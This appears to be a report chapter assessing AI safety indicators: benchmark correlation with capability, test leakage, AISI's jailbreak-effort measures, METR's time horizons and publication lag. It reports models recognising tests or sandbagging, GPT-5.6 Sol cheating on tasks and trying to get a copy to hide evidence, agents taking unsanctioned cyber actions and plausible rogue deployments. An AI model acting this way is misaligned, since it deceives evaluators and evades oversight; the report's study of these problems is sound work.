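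About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability. The correlation was strong for tests of truthfulness, alignment and resistance to fixed sets of adversarial prompts, but weak for tests of bias and resistance to attacks that adapt to the model. More capable models tended to do worse on tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and knowledge useful for weapons. Ren and colleagues warned of safetywashing, in which developers present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

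A hypothetical example with five models shows how to detect the problem and correct for it:

| Model | Capability score | Safety score | Safety score expected from capability | Adjusted safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 58 | 56 | +2 |
| B | 50 | 55 | 61 | −6 |
| C | 60 | 70 | 66 | +4 |
| D | 70 | 73 | 71 | +2 |
| E | 80 | 74 | 76 | −2 |

Ranking the models by capability gives almost the same order as ranking them by safety. Only A and B swap places, and the rank correlation is 0.9, where 1 would mean identical orders. To adjust for capability, an analyst fits a straight line through the five pairs of scores. Here the line is:

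expected safety score = 36 + 0.5 × capability score

The adjusted score is the actual safety score minus the expected one. Model E has the best raw safety score, but it scores slightly lower than expected for its capability. Model C has the best adjusted score. If C's developer released a successor with a capability score of 80 and a safety score of 78, the raw safety score would rise by 8 points, but the adjusted score would fall from +4 to +2. To follow progress over several quarters, the analyst has to keep using the same line, because refitting it each time would return the average adjusted score to zero.

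Entangled scores would also distort a risk index. Under the simple formula given earlier, model A has an index of 16.8 and model E has 20.8. E is twice as capable, but its index is only about a quarter higher because its extra capability also raises its safety score. If the higher safety score reflects better understanding of the test questions instead of stronger safeguards, the index understates how much the danger has grown.

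### How well the objection applies to the platform

Safety improvements still matter when they come from greater capability. If a more capable model gives fewer false medical answers, patients benefit. This is a reason to publish the raw score as well as the adjusted one, which shows whether a developer has done more for safety than competitors with similarly capable models.

The platform also avoids one of the mistakes that the 2024 study revealed. It counts WMDP, a test of knowledge useful for weapons, as a measure of capability, so a higher score raises the risk index.

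The first report provides some evidence against the objection. Reasoning models scored far higher than other models on capability but about the same on safety. If the safety tests mainly measured capability, reasoning models should have scored much higher on those too. The developers might have weakened safeguards in reasoning models by just enough to hide the effect, but that would be an unlikely coincidence.

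Results from *DeepSight* (2026), a toolkit for testing the safety of language models, also suggest that the scores do not all reflect one general ability. In its comparison of frontier risks, eight different models held the top places, and no model came first on more than two dimensions. If one general ability were behind all the scores, a few models should have come first on most dimensions. This is only indirect evidence, because chance can also spread first places among models with similar scores.

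The claim that half of all safety benchmarks mainly measure capability may not hold for the platform's tests, and models from 2024 are a poor guide to those from 2026. Concordia AI could easily settle this for its own tests. It already has a capability score and a safety score for every model, and it could publish the correlation between them with each edition.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it can tell that someone is testing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that safety testing before release is becoming harder because models are increasingly aware that people are studying them, according to *Yoshua Bengio*, a Transformer article about the report's chair.

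Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of the test prompts and refuses all of them, while it refuses a share *q* of the prompts it takes for real requests. Its measured refusal rate is then:

measured refusal rate = *r* + (1 − *r*) × *q*

If *q* is 60% and the model recognises a quarter of the prompts, the test shows a refusal rate of 70%. If the next model recognises half of them, the rate rises to 80%, and a quarterly series would show progress even though both models would refuse 60% of real requests.

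The effect may differ between tests. A multiple-choice chemistry question obviously comes from an exam, but recognizing this doesn't help a model know more chemistry. The model could answer badly on purpose, which would make it look less dangerous than it is. Tests of honesty and refusal are more vulnerable because the model only has to choose the approved answer.

Testers can estimate the effect by giving a model the same request in the style of a benchmark and in the style of a real conversation. A large difference in refusals would show that the benchmark score is a poor guide to ordinary use, but a small difference could mean that the model recognised both versions as tests.

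### Tests that wear out

Benchmarks also become less useful over time as models approach the maximum score. By the first report, the best scores on CyberSecEval 2 and WMDP-Cyber were 91.7 and 88.0. At the previous year's pace, they would have reached 100 in about three and eight months, respectively. Progress normally slows near the maximum, but both tests would soon have been of little use for measuring the strongest models. METR has had the same problem with its own set of tasks.

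Leakage can spoil a test much sooner, because public questions can end up in a model's training data, either by accident or because a developer wants a better score. Leaked questions make a model look more dangerous than it is on a capability test and safer than it is on a refusal test, where it can learn to refuse the published prompts while still answering similar ones.

The usual defence against leakage is to keep some questions private. Scale AI has published 500 of the more than 1,000 prompts in *Fortress* (2025), its test on weapons, terrorism and crime. If a model refused 90% of the public prompts and only 75% of equally difficult private ones, the gap would suggest leakage. Scale AI also pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one on a related subject, so a model can't do well on both measures by refusing everything that mentions a pathogen.

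Private questions make the results harder for outsiders to check. They also don't stay entirely private, because testing a closed model usually means sending the questions to the developer's computers. A contract can forbid the developer from keeping them, but the tester may be unable to confirm that the developer complied.

Replacing some questions in every edition limits the damage from saturation and leakage. To keep scores comparable, the tester keeps a few old questions as anchors. Suppose a new edition keeps 20 questions out of 100, chosen to be typical of the old test. If the models average 75% on these anchors and 60% on the new questions, the new questions are about 15 points harder. Adding 15 points to each model's score on the new questions puts it roughly on the old scale, so a score of 58% becomes 73%.

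However, the anchors are the oldest questions in the test, so they are the most likely to have leaked. If the models would have averaged only 65% on them without a leak, the new questions are only 5 points harder, and the correction overstates progress by 10 points. The tester should keep the anchors private and retire a few in each edition, before developers have seen them too often. It can also drop any anchor if scores on it suddenly rise much faster than scores on the others.

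## Independent testing by the UK AI Security Institute and METR

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body set up in November 2023, and the nonprofit METR often get more access than Concordia AI, which tests roughly what any paying customer can use. AISI and METR can test some models before release or with different safeguards. They mostly measure capability, which doesn't show whether a model's developer has become more careful. But AISI also measures how much work it takes to break a model's safeguards, which is one of the few direct measures of whether safety work is succeeding.

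At first AISI shared its results mainly with the government and the companies. Its first public overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, came out on 18 December 2025. It draws on tests of more than 30 models and focuses on language models released between 2022 and October 2025.

### What privileged access buys and what it costs

Testers who can use a version of a model with fewer safeguards learn what someone could get from it by defeating those safeguards. If the model refuses every question about pathogens, they learn little about its capabilities in that area. Early access also lets the developer fix weaknesses before customers use the model. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), AISI tests models both before and after deployment and shares its findings with the companies.

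AISI also has the resources to run studies that go well beyond benchmarks. In one, non-experts writing a virology protocol had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one if they used frontier models rather than only the internet. Odds differ from probabilities, so if 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of about 54% with AI. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index complained that no company had run a trial of this kind on its flagship model. AISI's trial can't fill that gap for any particular company, because AISI doesn't name the models.

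AISI doesn't name models or companies in its other results either. It aggregates its findings because it wants to show trends, not compare developers. Readers can see from the graphs the month in which the best available model passed a given level, but not whose model it was. This makes the results much less useful for judging whether Google or OpenAI has become safer.

Outsiders can repeat only part of the work. AISI has released its testing software and published a paper on RepliBench, its set of tasks related to self-replication, so other teams can run similar tests on today's models. Its chemistry and biology questions are private, and it withholds the details of high-risk tests to prevent misuse. Even a team that had all the questions couldn't check an old result without knowing which model produced it.

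AISI has good reason to keep dangerous test material secret, but less reason to keep model names secret, particularly as it has since published detailed results for named models. It could at least give each model a code that stays the same in every graph and edition, and reveal the name once the company has replaced the model.

METR names the models, but it accepts other restrictions. For its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw written reasoning and answers to questions about the company's practices. In return, it signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication. METR says it understood the review to be about confidential information and changed no conclusions as a result. It also says OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion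 about risk that relied on non-public information, and that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR deserves credit for saying so. But readers can't tell from the published evaluations how often companies block a conclusion, because a blocked conclusion would not appear in them.

Tests of dangerous capabilities can also cause harm. AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. It has since tightened the security of its testing systems and says more work remains.

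### Safeguards measured in hours of expert work

To test safeguards, AISI's specialists pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a range of harmful requests. They have found one in every system they have tested, so a pass-or-fail test would not distinguish between systems. AISI therefore records how long the specialists took to find each one.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed about 10 minutes to defeat the earlier system's safeguards against biological misuse and more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, to defeat the later system's.

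The hours of effort needed to break a safeguard are a good measure of its strength. They have no upper limit, unlike a refusal rate, which can't go above 100%, so the measure won't saturate the way benchmarks do. It also matters in practice, because most attackers have limited time and skill.

The safetywashing objection, that safety scores mostly track general ability, seems weak here too. AISI and the startup Gray Swan compared models' scores on a standard capability test with their resistance to attacks collected in a public competition. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The study measured how often attacks succeeded rather than how long experts needed, but it supports AISI's view that safeguards are strong mainly where companies have invested in them.

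The 40-fold figure is much weaker evidence of a trend and is close to the best case. It comes from two tests, and AISI chose to test biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. Other recent systems could still be broken with basic, widely available attacks. Progress was also much smaller outside biology and for models that anyone can download. AISI says that progress can look rapid or very muted depending on which systems and requests a tester picks.

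The time needed also depends on what attackers already know. The 10-minute result was possible because a working attack was already public, while the 7-hour result required a new one. If someone published the new attack, the next person might also need only minutes, even though the developer had changed nothing. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once such a tool exists, the hours people needed in 2025 are a poor guide to how much effort an attack takes.

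AISI counts an attack as successful if the model complies with the harmful requests, but warns that compliance doesn't show whether the answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them.

AISI could turn this measure into a proper indicator with fairly little effort by testing systems from every leading developer on the same categories of request, with several experts per system working under the same time limit. The median time is a convenient summary because it doesn't require every expert to succeed. If four experts needed 2, 3, 7 and 9 hours and a fifth gave up after 20, the median would be 7 hours. Repeating the exercise on each new flagship would show whether a company's defences were getting stronger, which no other indicator covered so far shows directly.

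### A trend that aged within months

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take, was doubling about every eight months. This estimate appeared in the December overview. By February 2026 AISI had a new internal estimate of 4.7 months, which it gave in a May post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* By May, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were part of a new, faster trend.

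The length grows 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every eight months, and almost sixfold if it doubles every 4.7 months. AISI staff had replaced the eight-month figure within about two months of publishing it, but for another three months a reader of AISI's main public report would still have planned around the slower rate.

New models may not explain the whole revision, though. The February estimate starts in late 2024, while the December overview describes growth since early 2023. If the November estimate used that longer period, some of the apparent acceleration comes from starting the line later. Other estimates show how much the starting date matters:

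| Estimate | Tasks | Doubling time over a longer period | Doubling time over a recent period |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, January 2026 | Software | 196 days since 2019 | 89 days since 2024 |
| Lyptus Research | Cyber offence | 9.8 months since 2019 | 5.7 months since 2024 |
| AISI | Cyber | 8 months, November 2025 estimate | 4.7 months since late 2024 |

The Lyptus figures come from The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Changing the starting date alone cuts METR's doubling time by more than half. All three rows suggest that progress really has sped up, but any report of a doubling time should include its starting date.

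AISI checked whether its February result depended on any one model. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. A bigger concern is that the test is nearly too easy for the newest models. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt.

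They managed this under a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) per task. AISI uses the limit to keep results comparable over time, and accepts that it understates what models can do. Without it, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The comparable results are therefore becoming less representative of real use, where an attacker can pay for more computing. In larger simulated attacks, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, and performance was probably still improving at that point.

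AISI also saw results change without a new model release. After it had written about Mythos Preview, it received a later version of the model. This version completed both of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks, solving one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. A rule that requires a test only when a company announces a new model would not have covered this version.

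### The overview and the posts on single models

When the overview came out, AISI said in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it aimed to publish regular editions, but did not say how often. As of late November 2026, AISI's blog had not announced a second edition, and the newest models in the first were more than a year old.

In 2026, AISI published evaluations of Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K3 (jointly with its American counterpart, CAISI) and GPT-6 Astra. These posts name the model and appear early enough to be useful while people are still deciding how to deploy it. On 28 September, for example, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Readers couldn't track one company's safety record over time in this way from the anonymous overview.

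However, the posts don't form a series. Most of those on named models concern cyber capability, and AISI chooses the topic afresh each time. In December, for example, AISI estimated the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, using other organisations' measures of general capability and software tasks. In a 2026 post it estimated the gap for cyber tasks at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A reader who compared the December estimate with the later one would miss this narrowing and conclude that almost nothing had changed.

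A full overview once a year would be enough if AISI also kept a short table of fixed measures, with model names, and added a row after each evaluation. One column should show hours of expert effort.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, already works this way. It is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes people, that METR predicts a model has a 50% chance of completing. It indicates how difficult a task the model can handle, not how long the model runs, since models usually finish much faster than people.

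METR first estimates how long each task in its collection takes a skilled person. Most are software, machine learning or cybersecurity tasks that a computer can score. A model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

odds of success = (*h* / *t*)^β

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the odds of success are even. If *h* is 4 hours and β is 1, the odds of success are 4 to 1 (80%) on a one-hour task and 1 to 4 (20%) on a 16-hour task.

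A model's success rate varies more among tasks of similar length than the curve shows. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's online tracker, gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR publishes its data and analysis code. Outsiders can redo the calculation and fit other curves to the data, but they can't rerun most of the tests because about 85% of the tasks are private.

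### Revisions, errors and wide margins

In January 2026 METR expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks. METR (2026) handled this rebasing better than the Foundation Model Transparency Index handled its own, because it estimated horizons for the same models on both versions. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Because METR published both sets of numbers, readers can see that the new tasks account for the difference. METR could re-estimate horizons for only 14 of its 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others.

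On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, a penalty on steep curves that had made every curve too flat. For the strongest models, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task, so the mistake inflated the newest models' time horizons most. METR (2026) reported that the correction cut their horizons by up to 20%. METR had added Claude Opus 4.6 to its tracker only 11 days earlier, but values for some older models had been public for months.

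A 20% error is small compared with the other uncertainties. After the correction, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Using only the private tasks would have reduced it by almost five hours, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model did so well on a few public research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate.

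A model's estimated horizon can also fall when its record improves. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's occasional failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the estimate dropped from 12 hours to 9, because the curve became steeper once it no longer had to allow for failures on easy tasks.

Human completion times are another weak point. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. A contributor of one task complained in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* that METR's data gave 18 hours for the easy version of the task and 10 hours for the hard version.

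Critics argue that all this makes the measure too noisy. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude came out 15 months later and was clearly more capable. One of the main researchers behind the time horizon largely agrees about individual models, writing in METR (2026) that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. But he defends the long-run trend, because it covers such a wide range of task lengths that errors of this size barely affect it.

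That defence is convincing, but it weakens the case for updating model by model. AISI estimates from METR's data that time horizons at 80% reliability double every 4.2 months. At that rate, they grow by about 30% in the seven weeks that a typical leader stays in front, while METR's error margins have usually been about a factor of two in each direction. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, since the same tasks tend to be hard for different models, but one new entry still gives little evidence about whether progress has sped up since the last.

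### When the tests run out

METR's tracker is one of the fastest indicators of its kind. An evaluation typically takes at least one or two weeks, and METR posted its result for Opus 4.6 15 days after Anthropic released the model. METR added eight models between 3 February and 8 May 2026, then added none for at least three months, up to mid-August. It had skipped Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

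METR acknowledges that limited staff time explains some of the gaps. But the last entry, Claude Mythos Preview, came with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, none takes more than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on five of those 31. METR's policy is to publish an estimate once it is confident in it, and it often isn't when a model is near the upper limit of what the tasks can measure.

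GPT-5.6 Sol showed how badly the measure can break down there. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. Cheating here means exploiting a flaw in the test or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. The result depends almost entirely on how METR scores those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
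|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

For example, a model that solves four out of ten long tasks, fails two and cheats on four has a success rate of 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if those attempts are excluded and 80% if cheating counts as success. Counting cheating as failure may understate ability, since the model might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut. Counting it as success rewards something other than the skill being tested. Excluding the attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, so the interval rules out very little.

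METR didn't regard any of the three numbers as a sound measurement, so it relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. It concluded from these that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't far beyond other leading models and couldn't fully automate AI research.

Publishing faster would not have fixed any of this. The formula for evidence age assumes that each new edition contains a usable measurement. A tracker with a two-week lag can be almost current, yet its measurements can still be too imprecise to distinguish 11 hours from 270 hours.

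Longer tasks would help, but they would soon be too short as well. Doubling the length of the longest task would extend the tests' useful life by only one doubling time, or about four months at the recent pace. To extend it by a year, METR would need tasks about seven times as long, raising the maximum from 30 hours to more than 200. Timing three people on each of ten such tasks would take 6,000 hours of skilled work. METR would have to start well before there were models that required such tasks, and the tasks would have to resist cheating. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so the problem isn't limited to METR's tasks.

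The ceiling also affects a different kind of time horizon. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures the model's performance when it doesn't write out its reasoning. The baseline estimate is 7.2 hours, with an interval that starts at 13 minutes and has no upper limit, because the model scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks.

Until harder tests exist, the entry for such a model should be a lower bound, such as "more than 16 hours". This is less precise than a point estimate, but unlike a missing entry, it would show readers that METR had tested the model and had no tasks hard enough to measure its limit.

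METR has also begun to rely less on any single test. METR (2025) set out a plan to assess whole companies periodically, and the first Frontier Risk Report followed in May 2026. METR gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information on how the companies used them (*Progress Report*, 2026). It combined benchmarks with open-ended challenges, incident records and checks of the companies' monitoring, including work by a METR researcher inside Anthropic.

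METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It judged that the agents couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation, but it expected more robust deployments to become much more plausible within months. Another team would struggle to reproduce this judgement because it would need the same access and might weigh the evidence differently. But the assessment covers models the public never sees, which matters because a company can use a model internally long before releasing it.

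Deep access also helps testers work out why a count of misbehaviour has fallen. OpenAI had reported several incidents involving GPT-5.6 Sol to METR, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the company had caught and shared such behaviour. If a later model misbehaved much less often, METR could become more worried, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR says that testers can't tell from an ordinary evaluation before release whether a model is behaving better or concealing more, and that they would need extensive access to the company's internal systems to find out.

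## The International AI Safety Report and the age of published research

The International AI Safety Report summarises existing research, whereas AISI and METR run new tests. The report covers what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong, and how companies and governments manage the risks. Governments started it at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, AISI helps to run its secretariat, and governments help to choose the experts who review it. The report tracks a few indicators of safety progress but doesn't grade companies.

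### Who writes and checks the report

More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A team of more than 30 people writes the text, and outside specialists comment on early drafts. The full draft then goes to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel. The writers consider the comments and decide on the final text.

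According to the AAP press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of the panel. The announcement of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* on Bengio's website lists 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU, each of which nominated one member. The countries include China but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. The panel gives only technical feedback, so a country does not endorse the findings by nominating a member.

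Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were among 18 companies that reviewed the report's second edition. The companies can correct factual mistakes that outsiders would miss, but they can also comment on how the report describes them. The report has 1,451 references in 220 pages, so readers can check individual claims. Judging whether the writers chose the right studies is much harder, and a second team could read the same research and stress different findings.

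### Four publications and their lags

| Publication | Newest evidence | Published | Reporting lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First edition | Early December 2024 | 29 January 2025 | About 8 weeks |
| First Key Update | August 2025 or later | 15 October 2025 | At most 11 weeks |
| Second Key Update | 29 September 2025 or later | 25 November 2025 | At most 8 weeks |
| Second edition | End of November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 9 weeks |

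Only the second edition states a cut-off for its evidence, which had to be "published before December 2025". The date used for the first edition is the end of its writing period, as reported by the law firm Wiggin. The date for each update is that of its newest datable evidence, which is a set of test scores from August 2025 in the first update and a result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the second.

Eight weeks was already long enough to cause trouble in the first edition. In a lecture, *2025 AI Safety Report*, Knott told students that OpenAI's o3 appeared after the writing had ended, and the team added a last-minute note about it from the chair.

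In the foreword to the first update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*), Bengio explained that the updates were needed because AI was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace", with significant changes sometimes arriving within weeks. The same day, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, gave the example of reasoning models, which were new and poorly understood when the first edition came out. Nine months later, millions of people used them every day.

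The updates shortened the interval between publications but did little or nothing to shorten the lag. Without them, someone who consulted the report at a random time between the two editions would have relied on evidence about 34 weeks old on average. The first update cuts this to 23 or 24 weeks for the topics it covers. For topics in neither update, the average stays at about 34 weeks. The gain is modest because the first update came more than eight months after the first edition.

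No Key Update seems to have followed in 2026. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025), a web page last revised on 1 June 2026, still lists only two updates. By early December 2026 the second edition's evidence was a year old. If a third edition comes out in February 2027, the average reader of the second will have relied on evidence about 35 weeks old. A leading model typically stays the leader for seven weeks, a fifth of that time.

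The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a newer body that Bengio also co-chairs, may be taking over part of the job. It has 40 members and a mandate to report every year. It published its first report on 1 July 2026, according to L'Express' *Rapport de l’ONU sur l’IA*. In September it presented another, on AI agents, after agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models (Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*). The break-in happened in July, so a panel of scientists can evidently respond to an event in about two months, at least on a single topic.

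### What the short updates gave up

The first update covered capabilities and the risks that had changed most. The second update covered safeguards and risk management, but left out measures that help society absorb harm, such as protecting critical infrastructure. The second edition of the report covered those measures.

The updates also seem to have had much less outside review. The second edition acknowledges 71 informal reviewers, the 18 companies and about 30 civil society groups. The first update acknowledges five people for comments and support, and the second update acknowledges three. These lists may understate the amount of review, though. The Australian department lists four Australian organisations as contributors to the first update, and the government-nominated panel gave feedback on both updates.

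This trade-off was probably worthwhile for the first update. Much of that update reports test scores, and a hundred reviewers wouldn't make a score more accurate than five careful reviewers would. The second update had to judge how well safeguards work, and informed people disagree about that. It therefore needed wide review more than the first update did, but appears to have had slightly less.

### Counting companies with safety frameworks

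One indicator in the series, the number of companies with a safety framework, more than doubled in 2025 to at least 12, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). Anyone can check the count from public documents, and it goes out of date slowly because it changes only when a company publishes or withdraws a framework.

The second edition also gives the number 12, but for companies that "published or updated" a framework during 2025. A company that published a framework in 2024 and did not revise it in 2025 would be in the update's count but not in this one. The two figures therefore can't show whether the number of companies with frameworks changed between November and February.

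A worse flaw in the second edition's version, as an indicator of progress, is that a company can enter the count by weakening its framework. Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision, which removed a numerical threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, qualifies just as a company's first framework does. The second edition presents the figure as evidence that industry commitments have expanded. This is a fair description of adoption, since more companies did make commitments in 2025, but the count can't show whether the commitments became stronger. AAP's press release for the second update, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, was more careful and noted that the frameworks' effectiveness in practice remained uncertain.

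### How far published tests trail the best models

However quickly a synthesis comes out, it can include only what researchers have already published, and they often test models well behind the best available.

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured how far behind. They searched OpenAlex, a database of research publications, for papers about language models dated from January 2022 to 1 April 2026. Of 112,303 candidates, 18,574 evaluated a model and met the study's criteria. For 12,668 of these they could calculate a gap on Epoch AI's capabilities index:

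gap = score of the best public model at the time of testing − score of the model tested

The median gap between the tested model and the best model available at the time of testing was 10.45 points. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which are a major version and a model tier apart, differ by 7.9 points. Any delay between testing and publication adds to this gap. Some of the gap isn't due to age, since researchers often test a cheap model such as GPT-4o mini when a stronger one from the same family is available.

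The gap also grew by about 4 points a year, but researchers are not necessarily getting slower. If the best models improve by 10 index points a year, a researcher who is always nine months behind has a gap of 7.5 points. If the models improve by 15 points a year, the same delay produces a gap of more than 11 points.

The typical paper tests a model some way behind the best, but the size of the gap is less certain. Only 18.4% of the papers with full text available stated when the testing took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. This gap may be smaller because the estimated dates are too late, so that the audit compares some papers with models that didn't exist at the time of testing, or because researchers careful enough to record a date also choose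 better models. The smaller figure uses more reliable dates, but the larger one covers far more of the literature.

Two other audits measured the delay as a length of time. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) examined 40 papers and reports that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model each one named was typically 281 days old. The median was 395 days for journal articles and 56 days for preprints, which researchers post before peer review. However, the newest models tested in three preprints posted on 15 July 2026 were 455 to 722 days old.

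Iacono chose the 40 records for variety and was the only person to code them, with help from an AI model, so the medians don't describe the whole field. The method probably makes the research look more current than it is, because it dates each record by the newest model tested, even if most of the analysis used older ones.

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research 2023 to 2026*, had a much larger sample of 11,628 medical records and could calculate a lag for 5,775. The mean time between the release of the newest model a study named and the study's publication rose from 1.33 quarters in early 2023 to 6.08 in mid-2026 (from about four months to eighteen). Some increase was inevitable, because a model family with no new releases becomes a quarter older every quarter. If researchers had kept to the 2023 mix of models, the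 mean would have reached 10.92 quarters. Switching to newer models prevented a little over half of that increase.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that the delay comes mostly from the choice of model, which researchers can change, rather than from the time careful research takes. The median age of the models tested was 21 months in randomised trials, the most rigorous design in medicine, and three months in preprints. The main difference was that 62% of trials tested a discontinued model family, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families that were still getting releases, trials were no further behind than other designs, though only 22 trials fell into this group.

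The study also dates ChatGPT poorly, because it puts papers that name "ChatGPT" in the same family as GPT-3.5, a discontinued model. OpenAI has changed the model behind ChatGPT many times, so someone who wrote only "ChatGPT" in 2026 may have tested a far newer system. This family makes up more than a third of the records with a calculated lag, and its median lag is eight quarters, so eighteen months could be a considerable overestimate of the overall lag.

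### How delays add up in a synthesis

When a synthesis cites a test, the age of the tested model is the sum of several delays:

model age at reading = *m* + *s* + *L* + *t*

Here *m* is the model's age when the study appeared, *s* is the time from then until the synthesis's evidence cut-off, and *L* and *t* are the reporting lag and the time since publication, as before. If a study appeared 90 days before the second edition's cut-off, and its model was then 281 days old (Iacono's median), the model is about 18 months old when someone reads that edition four months after publication (281 + 90 + 65 + 120 = 556 days). The reporting lag, which the report's team controls most directly, accounts for only 65 of those days.

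The International AI Safety Report often has more recent evidence than journal articles provide, because it also uses leaderboards and developers' own documents, which appear much faster. These sources have other weaknesses. For example, companies can choose which results to publish.

Misreadings pass from source to source in the same way. Stanford's AI Index reported that the average Foundation Model Transparency Index score fell from 58 to 40, and Gringras and Salahshoor cite this fall as evidence of the same trend they found in reporting practices. Roughly two-thirds of the fall came from changes in which companies were scored. A policymaker who read the figure in a third or fourth publication would be unlikely to discover this.

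### When an old result is still true

Age alone does not make a result false. Iacono contrasts two ways of reporting one experiment. "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%" is a historical measurement that no later model can change, whereas "Large language models achieve 68%" is a claim about the present that can become false while the paper is still in review. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of abstracts state their conclusions about AI in general. They also point out that a tested model's distance from the best model is "not distance from truth", since a newer model might fail in the same way.

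Iacono sorts claims by how sensitive they are to new models. The examples here are hypothetical and concern safety:

| Kind of claim | Example | How it ages |
|---|---|---|
| Capability or ranking | No model can carry out this cyberattack unaided | Quickly, since one release can overturn it |
| Behaviour of a product | The chatbot refuses 80% of these requests | Quickly, sometimes without a new model, if the company changes a filter |
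| Pattern of errors | Splitting a harmful request into small steps gets past the safeguards | Unevenly, since the pattern may last while the success rate changes |
| Effect on people | Staff stop checking answers once they trust the system | Often slowly, unless the effect depends on how capable the model is |

Among claims about capabilities, those that say a model can't do something are the most likely to become outdated. If researchers show that a model can help a novice with a dangerous task, better models released later probably can too, unless their developers add safeguards. If the model fails, the result gives little assurance that its successor will also fail. Iacono quotes scores for OpenAI's models on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, of 33.2% for GPT-4o and 74.9% for GPT-5. The test conditions differed, so not all of the rise is due to the model, but a claim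 that such systems fail most of these tasks would have gone from true to false.

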